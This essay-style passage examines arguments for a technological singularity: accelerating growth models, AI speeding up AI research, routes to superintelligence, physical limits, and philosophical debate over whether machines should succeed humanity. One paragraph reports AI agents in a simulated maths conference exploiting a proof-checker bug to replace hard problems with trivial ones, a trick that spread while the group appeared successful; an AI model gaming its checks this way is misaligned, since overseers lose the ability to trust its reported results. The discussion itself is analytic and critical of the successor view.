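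Kurzweil agrees that every method eventually reaches its limits, but he argues that another then replaces it, so long-run growth consists of a "cascade of S-curves". Engineers shrank vacuum tubes during the 1950s until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, but by then portable radios already used transistors. By his count, the basic method of computing had changed four times before 2001, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, without any lasting slowdown.

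Progress in computing can continue after Moore's law ends if new methods keep raising the limit, but the resulting cascade of S-curves is not necessarily exponential. If a new method arrives every ten years and each raises the limit a hundredfold, long-run growth is exponential. If each raises the limit by the same amount, growth is linear, and if each takes longer to arrive than the last, growth may slow.

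Sometimes a technology has no successor. Jet airliners reached about 900 kilometres an hour in the late 1950s, and today's are no faster. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 until 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it.

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to succeed flat silicon chips. He was partly right, since manufacturers now stack circuits, but nanotubes have not replaced silicon. Much of the recent gain has instead come from less precise arithmetic, which accounts for a factor of about thirty in the graphics card above. Engineers can't repeat that gain, because a four-bit number has very little precision left to cut.

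### When feedback makes growth accelerate

One equation covers growth that fades, growth that stays steady and growth that runs away:

dW/dt = cW^(1+e)

The growth rate is then cW^e, so everything depends on the exponent e. Suppose W starts at 1 and is growing at 10% a year:

| e | Growth rate after 20 years | W after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5% | 4 |
| 0 | 10% | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 16 |
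| 0.5 | Infinite | Infinite |

When e is positive, W reaches infinity after a finite time equal to 1/e divided by the initial growth rate. Nobody expects W to become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

Kurzweil argues that each stage supplies tools for the next, and this holds in every row of the table. Even when e is −0.5, a larger W brings larger yearly gains, but the growth rate still halves in 20 years. Feedback alone therefore doesn't establish premise 2, because discoveries can get harder faster than the tools improve.

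In his 2005 appendix, Kurzweil considered positive values of e but rejected them because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world of finite matter and energy. He preferred dW/dt = W + W ln W, where the logarithm represents the benefit a network's members get from its size. This equation gives a double exponential, which grows extremely fast but stays finite at any given time, so his singularity is not one in the mathematical sense.

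Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a better reason to doubt infinite growth, which is that feedback takes time. If training an AI model takes three months, a company can complete only four rounds of improvement a year, and a limited number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Growth can reach infinity only if the rounds get shorter fast enough. If the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into four years.

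Some steps have a minimum length, however, so Ord thinks a period of rising growth rates would probably give way to fast but steady exponential growth, and eventually to a plateau. Premise 2 would still hold for a while, and how long would depend on how far people and machines could shorten each round.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best evidence that discoveries get harder is a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, which Becker describes. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about two-million-fold, doubling every two years. To keep up that pace, the industry had to increase its research effort eighteen-fold. Becker concludes that Moore's law is an example of diminishing returns, not accelerating ones.

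He is right about research by people, but the same figures suggest that progress could accelerate if the research staff grew along with the technology. An eighteen-fold increase in effort is one doubling about every ten years, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the number of transistors. Suppose, for simplicity, that twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. With a fixed research staff, e would then be about −0.2, and progress would gradually slow down. If the staff had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, e would have been about +0.8, and progress would have kept accelerating.

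Better chips did not lead to more chip designers. The exponent therefore depends both on how hard the discoveries are and on whether a technology increases the number of researchers who improve it.

Population history shows the same thing on a much larger scale. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to e = 1. More people had more ideas, which led to better technology, which fed more people. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to estimates of world population, and the curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026.

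That day has passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The population growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half, because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children. Technology kept improving, but the improvements no longer led to a proportional increase in the number of people who could improve it further.

### AI as a source of researchers

AI could restore that link. A company that makes its AI twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same computers, which doubles its research staff if the copies can do research.

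Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same equation in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software. They write e as λ − β, where λ measures how much adding researchers helps and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so e = 0.39. Software improvements now double the efficiency of training about every four and a half months. With e = 0.39, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. With a fixed staff of human researchers, the same figures give e = −1.01, so progress would not accelerate.

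These estimates are uncertain. For two of the three areas, the likely range includes values at which progress would fade even if AI did all the work. A λ above 1 is also suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the discoveries, whereas researchers usually duplicate some of each other's work. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power was growing rapidly in the same years and may explain some of the progress attributed to researchers. They add that software alone couldn't produce runaway progress if useful experiments had to grow as fast as the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether they do.

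### How much AI speeds up AI research now

AI's share of the research is rising quickly, though it does not yet do all of it. Anthropic proposed a way to track this share in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised.

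Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records. Claude then studied how staff carried out each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but it did none of the work entirely by itself. The obvious weakness is that Claude was judging Claude. The share of tasks also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 35% faster.

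At Anthropic, code output has risen much more than the speed of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024. People still have to review that code, and the review has become a bottleneck. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes an August 2026 report in which Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast.

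OpenAI has found a similar gap between activity and results. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in its research organisation. Each researcher was also running more experiments, though the company had more computing power too. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures, because the work that is hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck.

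Estimates differ on how much faster people would have to work before AI progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) puts it at about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated about forty times, roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing. The doubling could be close by Redwood's estimate but is still a long way off by Anthropic's.

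Outsiders can't easily settle this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The published version omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. In an earlier review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

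Forecasters are cautious about the next few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which experts estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They put it at 18%, even assuming that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

### What the measures leave out

Any claim about acceleration also depends on the scale used to measure progress. A post from Princeton University's technology policy centre (CITP) argues that exponential growth in computing power often produces much slower growth in the results people want from it. Its example is computer chess. Elo ratings measure players' strength, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially.

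Ord answers that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 100 points multiply a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so the straight line also represents exponential growth in the odds. Both descriptions are correct, which is a problem for premise 2 because the same chess programs made steady progress on one scale and exponential progress on the other. The point about what people want still stands, because a doctor with twice the computing power doesn't cure twice as many patients.

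The best public evidence of a rising growth rate is the length of tasks AI can finish, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Chan and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three since 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks can measure.

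Ord compares this measure with the average time a machine runs before it fails. A system that makes a mistake once every 10 hours on average completes about 90% of one-hour tasks. At once every 100 hours it completes 99%, and at once every 1,000 hours 99.9%. The first tenfold increase in the time between mistakes raises the success rate by nine percentage points, and the second by less than one. If the system stopped making mistakes on tasks of that kind, the average could become infinite, but the system might still be unable to do other kinds at all. The ability to do longer tasks is useful to anyone who wants to hand over a whole project, but it doesn't show that intelligence in general is growing at the same pace.

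Scores that combine many tests cover a broader range of abilities, but the growth rates calculated from them are very uncertain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) describes Anthropic's estimates of how much the rise in its models' scores on one such index had sped up when Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026. The pace had increased 1.86 times when measured from one earlier model and 4.28 times when measured from the next. One unusually large model could produce either result without any lasting change in the speed of research. The evidence that AI was speeding up its own development would be much stronger if the faster pace continued through several models while spending on computing power grew no faster than before.

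## Whether machines can go beyond human ability in general

Premise 3, that machines will surpass the limits of human ability, doesn't require progress to accelerate. Steady progress would eventually be enough, unless something stopped it near the human level. Calculators surpassed people at arithmetic long ago, so the premise is only interesting if it concerns ability in general.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a high bar for superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that first appeared in June. It would have to reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years, and finish about ten times sooner, in virtually every field that people care about. They give the imaginary experts only the technology of 2010, since with better tools the experts might build a superintelligence and let it solve the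 problem. AGI only has to match the median person at most cognitive tasks.

### Room above the human level

A human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Digital minds have neither limit, and Genewein and colleagues list six advantages that grow as computers improve. A digital mind can exchange information faster than a person, think faster and remember more. It can also move to a better computer, run many exact copies of itself at once, and pool what those copies learn.

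The most important advantage of machines may be that they can be copied. Training a new surgeon takes more than ten years, but a company can start another copy of an AI model in minutes, with everything the first one has learned. Copies can also combine the changes that learning makes to their weights, so each could practise on different cases and all could benefit.

These advantages multiply whatever ability a system already has, so a thousand copies of a program that can't read an X-ray still can't read one. Biological minds may also have their own strengths. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep concepts because they communicate slowly. They can't pass on everything they perceive, so they have to work out what matters. A machine that can transmit everything might never need to do this. Genewein and colleagues respond that models trained on human writing seem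 to learn many human concepts, but they aren't sure that this is enough.

### Four ways past the human level

The most familiar way from AGI to superintelligence is to keep training larger models on more data. According to Genewein and colleagues, each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to ten. Money, chips or electricity could run short before such growth produced superintelligence. Good new text may run out within this decade, and models trained carelessly on other models' output get worse.

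AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, suggests a way around the shortage of data. It searched for better moves than its first guess, then trained on those moves. This improved its next guesses, which gave the next search a better starting point. The method worked because it's easy to tell who has won a game of chess, whereas most real work has no such clear result.

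If scaling stalls, researchers may find a new kind of AI. For example, most of today's models stop learning when their training ends, and a system that kept learning from its work might need far less data. Nobody can forecast such discoveries. The advantages of a new method may also appear only at large scale, so a company would have to spend heavily on it, using chips and software designed for the old method, before knowing whether it worked.

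Discoveries may also get harder to make, but AI could supply the extra effort if it could do the research. Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a given AI system to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after about two years without spending more. The chip industry took about four decades to increase its research effort by the same factor.

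Going beyond human ability may require a new kind of AI. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, suspects that models trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but can't form new ones from raw observation. A model trained on as much text as today's, but limited to what people knew before Isaac Newton, seems very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. However, no single person of that time could have done so either. It took many generations of scientists, so the fair comparison is with a large group of AI systems that can run experiments.

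AI that improves AI could be the fastest way past human ability, depending on the growth rates discussed in the previous section. Genewein and colleagues compare three forms of this recursive self-improvement to processes in human evolution. AI can rewrite its own code or design better chips, which they compare to genetic change. It can produce proofs, tools and data for later systems to learn from, as human culture does. Groups of AI systems can also specialise, which frees resources for further work. They point out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. Human genes change so slowly that most of people's recent gains came from culture and cooperation. Developers can change a program's code in an afternoon, so the form that resembles genetic change could matter much more for machines.

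A self-improving system needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Automated tests become less reliable as systems get better at finding flaws in them. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Other agents tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they could not punish the cheats. The group appeared to be doing very well if judged only by the automatic proof checker. Self-improvement would also slow down whenever it had to wait for a large experiment or a new chip factory.

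Groups of AI systems might exceed people even if no single system did, just as a research institute can solve problems that none of its scientists could solve alone. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) suggests that AGI may arrive as such a group.

Larger groups need more computing power and more coordination, and copies of one model may miss the same errors. Suppose each of ten reviewers misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases, but if they are copies that fail in the same cases, all ten will miss it 20% of the time.

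Governments or companies could also slow AI down deliberately. Genewein and colleagues expect, with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass through it fairly smoothly. Progress would stop exactly at the human level only if several of these obstacles became impassable there. Lerchner's argument is the best reason to expect a stop near that level, because it ties what AI can learn to what people already know.

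### Many copies and one slow trial

Even if individual AI systems never became better than a competent person, tenfold growth each year for ten years would let ten billion copies run for every one that runs today, which is more than the human population. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, though this is an upper bound and assumes they run on cheap models.

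Genewein and colleagues think it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running much faster than a person, would amount to superintelligence. Whether they would depends on the work. A drug project might need 1,000 years of expert labour, which any number of workers can share, followed by a clinical trial that lasts a year. The systems could finish the labour much sooner, but the trial would still take a year.

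| Human-level workers | Shared work | Trial | Total | Speed compared with 100 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 years | 1 year | 11 years | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 5 weeks | 1 year | 13 months | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 9 hours | 1 year | 1 year | 11 times |

No number of workers can make this project more than 11 times as fast. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If a share s of the original time can't shrink, then n times as many workers speed up the project by a factor of

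1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

which never exceeds 1/s. Here s is 1/11. Workers who thought a million times faster would run into the same limit.

Better judgment can partly make up for slow experiments. If one candidate drug in ten works and each test takes a year, finding one that works by testing them one after another takes ten years on average. Choosing candidates so well that half of them work cuts this to two years. Testing ten of the original candidates at once gives a 65% chance of finding at least one that works within a year, but it requires ten times as many patients at one time.

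### What AI could do in late 2026

AI has gone furthest in mathematics, where a proof needs no patients or laboratory. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

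Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore the joint work of an expert and a machine, and it doesn't show whether Claude would have found a workable approach without Alpöge.

People contributed much less to the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts contained solutions or progress on 372 problems, and that the three withdrawn papers had a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Mowshowitz writes that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model therefore solved or made progress on about 9% of them with almost no human help. Genewein and colleagues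 mention further results, including a proof that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.

AI has also outperformed doctors in some tests of diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study, published in Science on 22 October, in which an AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. However, no one had to examine the simulated patients or persuade them to take tests. The hard cases would also normally go to specialists, who might have done better.

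AI has done worse at ordinary office work. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tested models on tasks from its staff's jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 of these tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

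In November, Hong (2026) published results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

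Claude models can help settle a problem that had been open for 167 years, but they can't yet draft a short research article that Epoch would accept from an employee. The evidence on drafting comes from only a few tasks at one organisation, and Epoch set the standard itself.

The word "superhuman" therefore means little until someone names the task and the people in the comparison. The type of feedback probably explains part of the contrast. A model can make thousands of attempts at a proof because a computer can check each one, but no program can reliably check whether an article emphasises the right finding.

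*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls the newest models "almost" AGI, and defines AGI as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. Mollick finds that the models still fall well behind people at important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors. Such weaknesses can become bottlenecks, but they may not last long. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, the average for Anthropic's leading model rose 17 points in about a month.

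### Is there a ladder of intelligence?

AI models differ from one another as well as from people. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics scale but scored 164 on Epoch's software engineering scale, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first on their test of 206 tasks in 11 fields but did badly at software engineering.

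Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, argued in 2017 that unevenness of this kind is normal. He rejects a ladder of intelligence for much the same reason that Gould rejected a ladder of evolution. He argues that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence, because each thinks well in some ways and badly in others. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid several thousand acorns. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and that AI will produce many new kinds of mind that are different from human minds rather than superior to them.

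Kelly is right that a single ranking depends on how much each ability counts. Suppose an AI system scores 95 in mathematics and 65 in design, while a person scores 60 and 80. If the two subjects count equally, the AI wins by 80 to 70. If design counts for four-fifths of the total, the person wins by 76 to 71. But if the AI's design score rose to 85, it would win under any weighting. One mind can therefore be better than another at a task, however the abilities are weighted, if it is better at every ability that matters for the task.

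Genewein and colleagues rely on a formal measure of general intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who also worked on the DeepMind report. It adds up an agent's performance V on every task μ that a computer could simulate:

score = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ)

Here K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task, so a task whose description is one bit longer counts half as much. This puts all minds on one scale, but only by choosing how to weight the tasks, and the lengths depend on the programming language. Two agents with the same score can also be good at different things. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, so it defines a scale precisely but isn't a practical test.

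Kelly also thinks that no mind can excel at everything, because engineering always involves trade-offs. He points out that machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut people, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Trade-offs are unavoidable when resources are fixed, but a system with more resources can improve in every way at once. A modern laptop, for example, is faster, lighter and cheaper than one from 1995. Combining specialists is also much easier in software than in machinery. An AI agent can use a calculator, a chess program and a medical database in the same minute, while it is hard to build a crane that also sews.

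Kelly also asks why people couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence. His own account makes that unlikely, because he describes the human mind as a specialised product of evolution, confined to one corner of a vast space of possible minds. It would be surprising if evolving to survive on the savannah had produced the best possible mind for proving theorems, and the 2026 results suggest that it didn't.

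### Limits that apply to every mind

Physics limits how fast any mind can work. Light takes about 0.13 seconds to travel to the far side of the Earth and back along the surface. If a machine thought a million times faster than a person, it would wait what felt like a day and a half for a reply from a copy of itself on the far side. Very fast minds would therefore have to stay close together or work mostly independently.

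Physics also sets a minimum energy for computing. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Today's chips use more than a million times as much for each bit they process, so this limit would allow machines far more efficient than present ones.

Some problems have no general solution. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. Other problems have solutions that take too long to find. Genewein and colleagues say that even a superintelligence won't play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search too many possible games. That hardly matters in practice, since chess programs already beat every human player without being perfect.

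Limits on computation may also be less strict than people assume. Many computer scientists have believed the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that the work needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. 3-SAT is the problem of finding yes-or-no values that satisfy a list of simple conditions. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations of the hypothesis in 2026.

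Even if a refutation is correct, slower growth wouldn't make every such problem easy. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps for n unknowns takes about 10³⁰ steps when n is 100. A method that needs only 2^√n steps would take 1,024 for the same problem, but about 10³⁰ for one with 10,000 unknowns. Whether problems like 3-SAT have a truly fast solution is the P versus NP question, which Yam News listed as open in late November 2026.

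A lack of facts is harder to overcome by thinking. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Instruments that measured the air a thousand times more accurately would then extend a useful forecast by about ten doublings, or 20 days. A cleverer forecaster with the old instruments couldn't gain those days, because the data wouldn't contain the necessary information.

Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how cells age just by reading everything biologists have published. The published results conflict and leave gaps, so someone has to do more experiments, and those can't go faster than the cells grow. A superintelligence could still choose better experiments and learn more from each one.

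All these limits apply to people as well as machines, so although they restrict how far machines can go, they don't keep machines at the human level. Genewein and colleagues think that known limits can't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain, two of Kurzweil's main hopes. Theorems about hard problems usually concern the worst case or an exact solution, but a good approximation may be enough. For many problems, the only way to learn whether a good approximation exists may be to find one and try it.

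## Whether a next step would be a better one

Even if machines come to exceed people at nearly everything, within the limits of physics, premise 4, that people should welcome this next step, would still need its own argument. Many writers don't give one. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* reports that Google's Larry Page regards digital life as the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, but something can be natural and come next without being desirable.

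### From "is" to "ought"

The Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed this kind of leap in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He complained that writers on morals go along describing what is the case, then suddenly start telling people what they ought to do, without explaining how they got from one to the other. An argument can't validly reach an "ought" unless one of its premises already contains one. The argument for welcoming AI therefore has to look like this:

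1. AI is the next stage of evolution.
2. People ought to welcome the next stage of evolution.
3. So people ought to welcome AI.

Evidence about fossils or computer chips can support only the first line. The second is a moral claim, and anyone who relies on it has to defend it.

Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined "survival of the fittest", did defend something like it. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he argued that good conduct is more evolved conduct, which at its best enriches a person's own life, their children's lives and everyone else's at the same time. He had already drawn harsh political conclusions from similar ideas in *Social Statics* (1851), where he opposed state aid to the poor partly because such aid protected people whom nature would otherwise have weeded out.

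Spencer also conceded that life is good only if it brings more pleasure than pain. So in his theory pleasure makes things good, and evolution is at most a guide to where to find it. A machine that felt nothing would be no improvement by Spencer's standard, however evolved it was.

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Julian Huxley's grandfather and Darwin's best-known defender, replied in an 1893 lecture at Oxford, *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepted that human kindness had evolved, but pointed out that cruelty had too: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." And if the northern hemisphere froze again, he noted, the fittest plants there might be lichens. Huxley concluded that societies improve by resisting natural selection, as a gardener keeps out weeds. This conclusion doesn't follow from biology either, because it relies on a prior belief, which he openly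 acknowledged, that people should protect the weak.

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore criticised Spencer for treating "more evolved" and "better" as the same thing. If they meant the same, the meaning of the words would settle whether a more evolved creature is a better one, just as it settles whether a bachelor is unmarried. It doesn't, so the two phrases must mean different things.

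Moore's test is weaker than he thought. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it is. A modern follower of Spencer could likewise claim to have discovered that goodness is evolutionary advance, even if the word "good" doesn't mean that. They would then have to show that the two always go together, as chemists did for water, and in many cases they don't.

The fact that something evolved doesn't make it good. Some wasps lay their eggs in living caterpillars, and the grubs eat their hosts from the inside. Darwin wrote in 1860 that he couldn't believe a kind God had designed them. The smallpox virus also evolved, and it killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. Doctors had wiped it out by 1980, and hardly anyone thinks that was wrong. Nor does replacing other species make a species better than they were. The brown tree snake reached the island of Guam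 around the end of the Second World War, probably in military cargo, and eliminated most of its native forest birds. It succeeded because the birds had no defence against it, and the forest is worse off without them.

Sutton appeals to inevitability instead, and Truthdig quotes him as saying that "we should not resist" succession. But death is inevitable, and doctors aren't wrong to postpone it. If succession can't be stopped, resisting it may waste effort, but that doesn't make resistance wrong. People could also still affect when and how succession happens.

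### What evolution can contribute

The best modern attempt to draw values from evolution is probably the philosopher Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011). Kitcher begins with early human groups, whose members cared about one another enough to live together but not enough to do so peacefully. He argues that tens of thousands of years ago they began to agree on rules that made up for their limited sympathy. In his view, this is the function of ethics, much as pumping blood is the function of the heart, and a change in the rules is progress if the new rules perform that function better. Abolishing slavery was progress because it made people respond to wishes they had been ignoring.

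This explains moral progress without supposing that whatever evolves is good. But Kitcher still has to add the premise that people ought to continue the project, because having a function doesn't create an obligation. A tapeworm's hooks have a function, and nobody feels obliged to help them perform it. His premise is much easier to accept than Spencer's, because nearly everyone wants to live in peace with others. It also doesn't support the successor view. A handover that most people opposed would ignore their wishes on a huge scale, which is the problem Kitcher thinks ethics developed to solve. Machines with wishes of their own would have a claim to join the group, but not to replace its other members.

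### Adding up minds

Supporters of the successor view can drop the appeal to evolution and rely on their claim that, from an impartial standpoint, machines could have far more of what matters.

*Eigenism* (2026), which proposes an ethics covering both people and AI, illustrates where maximizing total happiness can lead. Suppose the resources that give one person a life worth 100 units of happiness could instead run 1,000 digital minds with one unit each. The total would rise from 100 to 1,000, so anyone who wants the largest total should replace the person. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, in which a large enough number of barely happy lives counts as better than any given number of excellent ones.

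*Eigenism* avoids the conclusion by denying that anyone can judge a population from "an impartial, disembodied view from nowhere". It values individuals for what only they can bring to a community, so a thousand near-copies add little more than one does. This works against a mass of identical, mildly contented programs, but not against the digital minds that Shulman and Bostrom describe, which could be far happier than people and just as varied.

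A better reply is that adding a happy mind to the world is different from replacing someone with one. If only total happiness mattered, it would be right to painlessly kill one contented person to make room for two slightly happier ones. Almost everybody would call that murder. The person who already exists would lose their life, while the other two would lose nothing if they were never created. So an impartial person can hope for a galaxy full of happy machines and still object to those machines replacing people who are alive now.

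Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humanity has absolute intrinsic value and that people should preserve it from extinction. They would consider creating a successor to carry on that value only if something like climate change or an incurable virus were about to end humanity. Their argument therefore gives no reason to end humanity in order to replace it.

Shapiro argues that even if machines were more capable and more moral than people, it wouldn't follow that they should take over the cosmos. Similarly, if your neighbour is kinder and cleverer than you, that may be a reason to take their advice, but it doesn't entitle them to your house. Shapiro also asks who has the authority to declare humanity unworthy.

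### Racism or love of family?

Supporters of the successor view reply that this is just speciesism. *Science and Speciesism* traces the word to the 1970s and credits the philosopher Peter Singer with making it popular. Singer compares speciesism with racism, and holds that comparable interests deserve equal consideration whoever has them. By this principle, if a machine could feel a pain exactly like yours, its pain would count as much. A superintelligence's interests would not count for more than a human's comparable interests just because it was more intelligent.

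The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison with racism in a lecture called *The Human Prejudice*. According to a summary on the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice* page, he thought the critics were trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe". The universe doesn't rank anything, but people who call humanity insignificant seem to imagine a cosmic judge who has compared it with other things and found it lacking. Christopher Grau quotes Williams as saying that there is "no other point of view except ours" from which human activities can matter or fail to matter. Grau also quotes an earlier book in which Williams wrote that humanism is a better name for speciesism.

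This is a good reply to Dan Faggella, who asks what would be best for the universe as a whole. It is less effective against someone who argues on behalf of the machines. If the machines were conscious, they too would have a point of view, from which human lives might matter very little.

Williams also noted that racists have usually given further reasons for their preference, such as a claim that some group is less intelligent, and that those claims are false. But someone who pulls a stranger out of a river because "it's a human being" isn't relying on any further claim that could be false.

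*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* summarises his best-known example, in which visitors from outer space are superior to people but disgusting to look at. They might also be wise and fair, and conclude that the planet would be better off under their management, perhaps without people. Williams thought it natural to ask a human who agreed with them which side he was on.

*A Sensible Speciesism?*, in which Grau defends Williams, sets out several objections by the philosopher Julian Savulescu. One is that species membership is arbitrary. Nobody chooses their species any more than their race, and some racists do treat race as a reason in itself. Another concerns Williams's theory that people have a reason to do something only if it connects with what they already care about. On that theory, Faggella has a good reason to side with the machines, because he cares most about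 the spread of consciousness. Williams could oppose him but couldn't show that he was mistaken.

Love of family is partial too, and most people admire it. Parents may pay for their own child's education and not a stranger's, but they may not take a stranger's kidney, even to save their child's life. People may favor their own when sharing what is theirs, but this doesn't excuse violating others. By this test, declining to hand the planet over to machines is like a parent keeping the family home. Tormenting a conscious machine for fun would be much closer to racism, and owning one or making it work without pay would also be closer to racism than to family love.

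The comparison with families has a weak point, though. Parents love their children partly because of the years they have spent together, and no one has that kind of history with all of humanity. Some people already talk to a chatbot more than to their neighbours. If relationships justify loyalty, a machine could eventually deserve more of it than a stranger on another continent. Williams avoided this problem by saying that loyalty to those who share a human form of life needs no justification, but that won't persuade anyone who thinks every departure from equality needs one.

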